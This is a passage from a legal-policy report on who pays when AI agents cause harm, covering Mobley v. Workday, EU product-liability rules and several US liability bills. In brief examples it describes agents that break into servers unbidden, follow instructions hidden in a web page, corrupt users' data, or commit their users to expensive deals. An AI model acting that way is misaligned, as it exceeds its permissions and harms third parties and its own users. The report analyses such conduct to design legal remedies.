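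The defendant in that case was the agent builder, although the users had chosen the task. Z could try the same approach against Y. But the federal statute requires intentional access, and while Perplexity meant its agent to enter Amazon's accounts, Y never meant its assistant to break into anything. The presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose would make the most difference here.

### Mobley v. Workday

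Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

Federal employment law covers employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's main claims continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. The court rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Kirin Chang quotes the court's central reasoning that the software was not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way" but taking part in the decision. The judge, Rita Lin, said that the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to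 filter out older applicants, by contrast, would not be an agent.

The alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Workday is a company with legal duties, so the case does not depend on whether software can commit a wrong. The statute would make the agent pay for its own part in the discrimination, whereas ordinary employer liability makes the principal pay for what its agent did. The employers could be liable too.

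Kirin Chang would decide whether a vendor is the employer's agent by how much weight its software carries in the hiring decision. A vendor whose software rejects candidates before any human sees their files would be an agent, but one that only supplies a database of candidates would not. The vendor would still be an agent if recruiters formally made the decision but almost never departed from the software's recommendation, so it could not avoid liability by adding a human who approves everything. A developer that only publishes an open-weight model would not be an agent, because the employer has not delegated anything to it. As with product liability, this favours a form of release that leaves the developer with less control.

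Chang sees support in California's regulations of October 2025, which define an employer's agent to include someone who performs the employer's traditional functions through an automated system. The regulations are useful to job applicants in California, but they don't give Z a claim, because the federal theory also depends on the wording of employment statutes, and no general statute makes an agent's supplier liable for break-ins.

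The court is still far from deciding whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for that approval as a low bar. Workday has since argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that are neutral on paper but hurt older people more. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, according to HR Dive, but Lin rejected the argument. She also let the claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

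More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It says that each customer chooses which features to turn on and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job. It also says that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

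If Workday wins on the first point, the agency theory could survive but be of little use, since few applicants could afford to prove, one job at a time, how much a recruiter relied on the software.

### What a liable deployer would change

A deployer that is liable for its agent's acts, as an employer is for an employee's, has good reason to take the precautions it is best placed to take. It can keep the agent away from tasks where mistakes are expensive, deny it permission to delete data or make payments, and have someone check its work. It also has a reason to use the agent less, just as car owners who are liable for a borrower's accidents have a reason to lend their cars less.

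The rule for independent contractors could undermine vicarious liability. If a deployer can escape liability by letting its supplier decide how the work is done, it has a reason to buy finished results from an agent it doesn't supervise. A statute could prevent this by making the deployer liable whether or not it had the right to control each step.

Deployer liability affects the model only through what buyers demand. In the example with three firms, suppose all the accidents would be torts if an employee had caused them. A deployer liable for the whole loss takes its own $5,000 precaution and still expects to pay $90,000 in damages. The developer's precaution would reduce those damages by $40,000 and costs $20,000, so the deployer should be willing to pay, say, $30,000 more for the safer model. The builder's precaution is also worth buying because it would reduce damages by more than it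 costs. If both suppliers take their precautions, the total cost of precautions and accidents falls from $95,000 to $70,000.

This works only if the deployer can tell which model is safer. If it can't, a developer that spends the $20,000 can't charge more for the result, and a rival that spends nothing can undercut it. A bank might test several agents before buying one, or negotiate an indemnity that shifts the loss back to the supplier, but a dental practice that wants an agent to book appointments will probably do neither. Better training also benefits every customer, so no single small customer has a reason to pay for it.

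## European Union law: the new Product Liability Directive and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Since 2019, EU institutions have proposed several ways to divide the cost of harm caused by AI. The first would have made the *operator* pay, meaning whoever controls an AI system and benefits from using it. This resembles the employer-style liability that Schneier wants for deployers. A later proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept liability for careless firms and made that liability easier to prove. The European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew it in 2025. The proposal that became law, a new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI.

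### Strict liability for operators

In 2019 a group of legal experts appointed by the Commission published a report on liability for AI and other new technologies. They recommended strict liability for operators of technology that puts others at increased risk, such as robots in public spaces. Users of less dangerous technology would be liable only if they were careless in choosing, running or monitoring it. The experts also thought a firm that would be liable for a human helper should not escape liability by using an autonomous system instead.

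The experts distinguished the *frontend operator*, who decides how to use the system and benefits from it, from the *backend operator*, who continuously defines the system's features and supplies essential support. For an agent, the frontend operator would usually be the deployer, and the backend operator would be the agent builder or a model developer that hosts the model. The experts would have placed strict liability on whichever operator had more control over the risk.

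The European Parliament can't formally propose laws, but in October 2020 it asked the Commission for one and supplied a draft. Under the draft, both operators of a system on a list of high-risk AI would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Force majeure would be their only defence. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. Operators of AI outside the list would be liable only for fault, but would have to prove they had taken care.

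Under the draft, a victim could collect from either operator, and the two would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. This would make compensation easier to obtain, but in the earlier example with three firms, no division of a single loss gave all of them a reason to take care. The caps would weaken incentives further, because if an agent did €5 million of property damage, its operators would pay only €1 million.

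Earlier in 2020, Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, had suggested holding one party liable instead. His study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, proposed strict liability for the party best able to control and manage a risk, so that the victim would have a single defendant to sue.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. In September 2022 it proposed two directives. One covered manufacturers' liability for defective products, and the other, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims against anyone whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to deployers as well as developers, and both companies and individuals could have brought claims under it.

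Under the AI Liability Directive, victims would still have needed a fault-based claim under national law, for a loss that law recognised, because the directive would not have created a new kind of liability. Its two most important changes would have been a power to order disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation, both listed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

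The disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI systems. If a victim had a plausible claim and had tried to get the evidence without a court order, a court could order the firm that supplied or used the system to disclose the evidence. If the firm refused, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

To use the presumption of causation, the victim had to show three things:

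- The defendant had broken a duty of care that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The breach had probably influenced what the AI system did.
- What the system did had caused the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant disproved it. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link.

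Suppose Z had sued Company Y for failing to test how Alice's assistant behaves when it can't reach a file. The presumption would probably have spared Z from proving that a test would have led Y to fix the problem. But Z would still have had to prove that Y failed to test, which is where an outsider most needs help. Z probably could not have used the disclosure rule to get Y's records, because the rule covered only high-risk systems and a booking assistant is unlikely to count as one.

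### The withdrawal

In July 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and the member states a revised AI Liability Directive that gave companies that deploy AI more responsibility, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. That September the Parliament's own research service recommended adding strict liability, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports. The Parliament's internal market committee, however, thought the directive premature and unnecessary and wanted the Parliament to reject it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

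On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

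Critics called the decision a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The law firm Reed Smith thought ordinary civil law and the new product liability rules should be enough. That is a fair answer for someone injured by a defective product, but a poor one for a company like Z, which the product rules don't protect.

### One strictly liable operator, or fault?

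While the withdrawal was pending, the Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a second study. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, compares four courses of action:

| Option | Bertolini's assessment |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the directive | Member states will write their own rules, which will differ |
| Adopt it as proposed | Worse than withdrawal, because it helps victims little and stands in the way of a better law |
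| Rewrite it with a specific fault rule for high-risk AI | A clear improvement, and the second-best choice |
| Rewrite it with strict liability for high-risk AI | The best choice, ideally as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state |

Under the fourth option, a single operator would pay. Bertolini follows the 2020 draft in defining the operator as the entity that controls the system and profits from its use. The victim would not have to work out which of several firms made the mistake. The operator would insure against the cost, include it in its prices and claim from other firms in the chain.

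That right to claim from others determines how well the scheme prevents accidents. Every firm has a reason to take care if the operator can recover from careless firms all the loss that their carelessness added, but only the operator has that reason if it can't prove they were careless. Bertolini is more concerned with compensation than with prevention, because he finds no evidence that product liability makes firms spend more on safety than they already do because of regulation and reputation.

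Bertolini also allows for holding both the supplier and the deployer liable, instead of a single operator, to match the terms of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI safety. This option loses some of the simplicity that is his main argument.

The main argument for a fault-based rule is that firms would know what they must do. If fault meant breaking a specific duty in the AI Act, a firm that complied would know it owed nothing, while one that ignored the Act would risk paying for the whole loss. A fault rule also fits member states' existing tort law. The drawback is that victims would bear any harm that still occurs when every firm complies.

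Both options apply only to high-risk AI. The AI Act's main list of high-risk uses has eight categories, including hiring, education and law enforcement, but none covers booking a fitness class. Even under Bertolini's preferred rule, Z would therefore have only whatever claim national law gives it.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive. Manufacturers are liable for harm that a defect causes, whether or not they took care. The new directive's definition of a product includes software, whereas American courts are still arguing over whether software is a product. A recital in the preamble adds that this holds whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet, though information alone is not a product.

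| Party | Position under the directive | Defence specific to its role |
|---|---|---|
| Agent builder | Manufacturer of the agent, liable for defects in the model as well if it built the model in | None |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model is defective and makes the agent defective | The defect came from the agent's design or from the builder's instructions |
| Firm that substantially modifies a model or agent outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | Manufacturer of the modified product | The harm relates to a part it did not change |
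| Importer or authorised representative | Liable alongside a manufacturer outside the EU | None |
| Distributor | Liable only if it can't name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | It names one in time |
| Deployer that only uses the agent | Not liable | Not needed |

Manufacturers also include firms that sell another company's agent under their own brand and businesses that develop an agent for their own use. A bank may therefore be liable as a manufacturer if it builds its own agent, but not if it rents one.

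Unlike the American component rule, the directive does not make a supplier liable for helping to integrate a sound component. A developer that advises on approval steps therefore faces less risk under the directive, although one that does much of the design work might count as a manufacturer of the agent itself.

The builder is liable for other firms' components only if it integrated them or agreed to their integration. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending a brand, isn't agreement. Y built the browser tool into Alice's assistant, so it is liable for defects in the tool. If the assistant had found another company's agent on its own and asked it for help, Y could plausibly argue it never agreed to the connection. The rule gives builders a reason to vet the tools they choose, but it may also lead them to prefer open connections to a vetted list.

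Fine-tuning is a substantial modification if it meets the test in product safety law. Where that law sets no test, a change is substantial under the directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A firm that trains the safeguards out of an open-weight model and sells the result has probably made a substantial modification. The firm has a defence if the harm came from a part it did not change, but this defence suits a car better than a model, because fine-tuning may adjust parameters throughout the model.

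### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to describe a reasonable alternative design, which many American courts require. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, how it works with other products, and any ability it has to learn after release. A recital adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so Y's notice that its assistant may take unexpected actions would help Y much less in Europe than in the United States.

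The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. The court protects trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see a document, but the defendant cannot use them as a reason to withhold everything. These rules apply to all products, including AI that is not high-risk.

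The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An assistant that breaks into a server while booking a class is arguably another, though Y could reply that the software did what its makers had built it to do. Once the victim has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if harm of that kind typically follows from such a defect.

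A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If a defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that it is likely. In an AI case, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof hard. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

### Defences

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A hosted model stays within its developer's control as long as the developer can update it, so the developer remains liable for a defect that an update introduces.

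The most important defence for AI is *development risk*, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was in its control. A model developer could have made this argument about break-ins more easily before OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of July 2026. Bertolini objects that the defence brings fault back into a rule that is supposed to be strict. That is partly true, but even a careful firm can't use the defence if someone else could have found the defect.

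A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and a defective agent follows them, the manufacturer pays the victim in full and can try to recover from the criminal. The victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate the award, for example if she ignored a security update.

### Sharing the cost, and free software

Firms that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Suppose a defect in the model makes an agent corrupt the private photo archives of 1,000 people, who each pay €300 to restore them. They can claim the full €300,000 from either the agent builder or the model developer. If the builder has gone bankrupt, the developer pays everything. No contract can limit what either firm owes a victim, and national law can't cap it. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the old €500 deduction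 for property damage also disappears. This matters when many people each lose a small amount.

The builder that pays can seek to recover money from the developer, but the directive leaves national law to decide how they split the loss. If national courts make the firm whose product was defective bear the loss, both firms have a reason to take care, but splitting the loss in fixed shares would weaken it. A builder may agree in advance not to seek money from a very small software supplier, roughly one with fewer than 50 staff. This exception is meant for start-ups and won't help large model developers.

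The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a model and a company builds it into an agent for sale. The company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects, so it has a strong reason to test the model before using it.

It is less clear whether the directive covers open-weight models from large companies. A free product can still be commercial, and software supplied in exchange for personal data usually is. The directive probably covers a developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, but it doesn't address this case directly. Some open-weight licences also restrict use too much for the model to count as open source.

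### Alice's case under the directive

Under the new Product Liability Directive, only natural persons and those who take over their claims, such as insurers that have paid them, can seek compensation. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Pure economic loss and invasions of privacy are not enough on their own. According to a recital, leaking data is also distinct from corrupting it.

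| Victim and loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Z, for downtime and investigators | No, because Z is a company |
| A person whose data leaked and whose bank account thieves emptied | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A person who develops a medically certified illness after the theft | Possibly, if the defect caused the illness |
| A person whose private photos the agent corrupted | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
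| A freelance designer whose client files the agent corrupted | No, because the data were for professional use |
| Alice, if the agent had overspent on her card | No, because she lost only money |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example of the last gap. In October JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses. The directive would not let those customers recover the money from the firm that sold the agent.

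The directive's rules on proof are the most generous to victims of any examined so far, but they would not have helped in the three incidents of 2026 either. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, and the gym customer lost a place in a queue.

These victims need some other claim. Data protection law entitles people to compensation if a firm that handles their data breaks the rules, and the directive leaves that right intact. That right helps against Z only if Z's security was inadequate, and against Y only if Y was legally responsible for handling the leaked data. Otherwise the result depends on national law. French tort law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, while the main German provision on negligence protects listed interests such as health and property. Z could therefore have a reasonable claim in France and a weak one in Germany over the same break-in, the kind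 of fragmentation Bertolini predicted.

### How the AI Act's duties reach civil courts

The AI Act regulates safety and gives victims no general right to damages, but the duties it places on providers and deployers influence civil claims. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The model developer and Y are both providers. Alice is not a deployer, which matches the Singapore group's view of her.

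Providers under the AI Act will usually also be manufacturers under the Product Liability Directive. The court presumes that a product is defective if its provider broke a mandatory safety requirement in the AI Act, such as the logging requirement for high-risk systems, and that requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The provider then has to disprove the defect.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Since the new Product Liability Directive doesn't make ordinary deployers liable, a breach of these duties matters mainly in national law, as evidence of negligence. German law also allows a claim for breach of a statute that protects people like the claimant, and this claim can cover purely financial loss. Whether courts will treat the AI Act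 as such a statute is unsettled.

A deployer can also become a provider. If a business uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it has given the agent a high-risk purpose and takes on a provider's duties for it. Deployers therefore have a reason to use agents only as their suppliers intended.

These links will have little effect for now. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for the eight listed categories to 2 December 2027, so a victim can't rely on a breach of them until then. Duties for general-purpose models already apply. Their providers must give agent builders information about what a model can and can't do, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. It is unclear whether a court would treat these duties as product safety requirements. Even if the court didn't,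 Y could use the developer's failure to pass on test results as evidence when seeking recourse from the developer.

### Start date and national laws

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied, so a major update could bring an existing agent under the new directive.

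Member states have until 9 December to transpose the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules will cover apps and AI from 9 December, as Nicolas confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria had still not put a government bill before its parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

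A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a company under the directive. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and in some cases the victim can claim damages from the state for its delay.

Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. It allows them to differ on the development-risk defence, which Germany keeps for most products and Finland excludes. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for presuming a defect in complex cases, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

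### Calls for a new liability act

The agent break-ins of summer 2026 revived the argument over the withdrawn directive. In a parliamentary debate that October, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments had been reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already offered protection. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had made a similar point about the AI Act and autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

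Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, replied in an interview that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. His point about compensation is hard to dispute. His point about proof applies better to Alice's case than to the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible and recorded the missed warning in its own report. Reviving the 2022 proposal would do little for a company in Hugging Face's position unless national law also compensated its financial loss.

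*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants an act that also covers the development and testing of AI. This would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive gives a manufacturer a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, answered that the AI Act is already a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement for the AI Liability Directive.

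## American proposals: strict liability for developers, duties for deployers, and shields

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and even its provision on reckless damage requires that intent. If an agent breaks into a server without being told to, prosecutors may find no one who intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

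Victims can also sue under the hacking law, but only over a violation of it. The law rules out damages for negligently designed software, so Z couldn't use it against a developer for training its model carelessly. Victims can still sue for ordinary negligence, but they can seldom recover purely financial losses that way. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the hacking law, rely on the Federal Trade Commission or pass new legislation. Several members of Congress want new legislation, but they disagree about whether a careful developer should pay.

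### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be liable for harm in four situations:

- It took too little care over the system's design.
- It took too little care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
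- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

Only the fourth claim is expressly called strict in the bill. The developer would pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the bill doesn't define a defective condition, so courts would have to choose a test. In a claim over careless design, the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If courts required the same proof for the strict claim, it would differ little from negligence.

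The bill defines design broadly, to include the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that a tendency to break into servers was not part of the design. A court could also infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for obvious malfunctions.

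Unlike the European directive, the bill counts financial injury as harm, so the people who lost money to identity theft in Alice's case could claim from Company Y and the model developer, which both fit the definition of a developer. Z would have more difficulty, because the section on lawsuits lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as plaintiffs, even though the heading of the liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". Since the bill's definition of a person lists individuals and corporations separately, a court could well decide that Z can't sue.

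Deployers, by contrast, are liable under the bill only if they substantially modify the system, or if they intentionally misuse it and thereby cause the harm. A use that the developer intended is never misuse, so developers have a reason to define the intended uses narrowly. A deployer that grants an agent too many permissions and never reads its logs would normally owe nothing under the bill, though state negligence law might still apply. In the earlier example with three firms, if the deployer alone failed to take care, the total cost would be $75,000 instead of $70,000.

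If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer could seek reimbursement, but that is worth little against a bankrupt company. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer from the case if it neither modified nor misused the system. Businesses would therefore have a reason to buy from developers with money and a presence in the United States.

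Alice is a deployer because the definition includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. If Y and the model developer had both gone bankrupt, the identity-theft victims could, on a literal reading, claim from her everything those firms owed. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and an exemption for consumers would prevent it.

The bill has no rule for dividing a loss between two developers, such as Y and the firm that trained its model. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion its own conduct caused, so the victim would still bear part of the loss if one of them couldn't pay.

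Developers could not use contracts or terms of use to waive people's rights or to limit liability unreasonably. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that has published a model product liability bill, argues that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the model. Y probably could not block Alice's claim by relying on its term that makes her responsible for whatever the assistant does.

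According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. That would help people who have already suffered losses, but it could not change how much care firms took before the law passed.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

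Hawley returned to the subject after the break-ins of summer 2026. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he said that the people who make an agent recklessly should be responsible if it shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had formally introduced it, but LaCasse described only plans to do so in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

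The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for the two groups it covers:

| Defendant | Liable if |
|---|---|
| Operator | It knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| Developer | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

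Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Murphy said executives might go to prison. The threat of prison can influence managers even when their company can't afford to pay damages, but a criminal conviction would not by itself compensate Z.

Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. Most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the test for negligence. The claim could still help Z, because the hacking law's definition of loss already includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and revenue lost while a service is down. If the new claim used the same definition, Z could probably recover most or all of the $200,000 in the earlier example. It would recover nothing if the agent got round reasonable safeguards.

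The operator's test is much weaker, and it gives deployers a reason not to check what their agents do. A deployer that reads its agent's logs may learn that the agent attacks websites, but if it never reads them, it can say it didn't know. Applying the developer's "should have known" standard to businesses that deploy agents would remove this incentive. Alice could still avoid liability, since an ordinary user has little reason to expect a booking assistant to hack a server.

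The developer's test would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, because a court would have to decide whether publishing the model was itself a failure to take reasonable precautions. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the agent that agreed to an expensive sponsorship in Davos while its user slept.

### Liability for a careful developer

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

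Of these proposals, this one would change the result most if everyone in Alice's case was careful. Z would have to prove only that the agent had caused its loss, not what was wrong with the model's training. Much would depend on whether the final text covers purely financial loss and whether it treats an agent builder like Y as a developer. As in the earlier example with three firms, the developer would also need a right to recover from careless builders and deployers.

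Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended a narrower form of strict liability at the September hearing. According to LaCasse, he would apply it to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. For other losses, he suggested letting consumers sue both groups under the hacking law. Ohm's approach would cover patients harmed by an attack on a hospital, but Z could use the new right to sue only if it extended to businesses.

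Weil makes a more ambitious argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer used the safety methods reasonably available. But nobody knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could use every known method, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to weigh the remaining danger before deciding whether to release the model, and it would gain from inventing a better method. As Axios points out, this incentive applies while the developer can still test the model and add protections.

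Courts could adopt this rule without waiting for Congress. They already impose strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities* such as blasting, where a demolition firm pays for the damage even if it set the charges carefully. Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as abnormally dangerous too.

The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds the fairness argument that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that seek vast revenues from AI. Those companies would pass some of the cost on to their customers, but the customers chose to use the product, unlike Z and the people whose data leaked.

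### Paying for disasters that haven't happened

Ordinary damages give a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, with damages of $5 million. To raise the developer's expected loss by the missing amount, about $10 million, a court would add about $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million.

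Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement in these cases, because the damages are meant to charge for a risk rather than punish bad behaviour.

A court would probably struggle to estimate the one-in-a-million figure with any confidence, and changing it to one in 100,000 would raise the award to about $10 billion. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages would be valid. The award in this example is 200 times the compensatory damages.

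The method also depends on the two accidents having the same cause. If a patch could prevent the smaller accident without reducing the larger danger, the threat of punitive damages would encourage the developer to use it.

### Objections to strict liability

Existing law on abnormally dangerous activities doesn't fit AI agents well. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Agents mostly cause financial loss, and more than a billion people use AI. Weil's approach fits this test better if the activity is defined as training the most powerful models, which only a few companies do. Shavell's criticism of the common-use requirement would also help, but only if judges accepted it. A statute like the CLAIM Act would avoid this argument.

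Some members of the Singapore group worried that developers' liability would be open-ended, because one flaw in a popular model can affect every agent built on it and could lead to thousands of claims. They also thought users might be less careful if the developer always paid. That concern is reasonable for businesses that deploy agents, unless the developer can recover the money from careless ones. It matters less for Alice, who could have done little to prevent the harm.

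Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, argues that the AI LEAD Act would discourage companies from rushing unsafe systems to market without stopping useful ones. Both effects are possible, because a developer that must pay for harm may delay a dangerous agent and may also delay a harmless one if it can't yet tell them apart.

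Small developers have a stronger complaint, because the AI LEAD Act counts anyone who designs or substantially modifies an AI system as a developer. Two people who adapt an open-weight model would face the same rules as OpenAI with less money for testing and lawyers, and one claim could put them out of business. Congress could address this by limiting strict liability to the most capable models, but some victims would then have to prove negligence against firms with little money.

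### Shields for developers

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and accountants use their tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about its model and tell professionals about the model's known failures. According to NBC News, the protection would not cover reckless conduct or wilful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that outdated rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk even when a trained person uses the tool.

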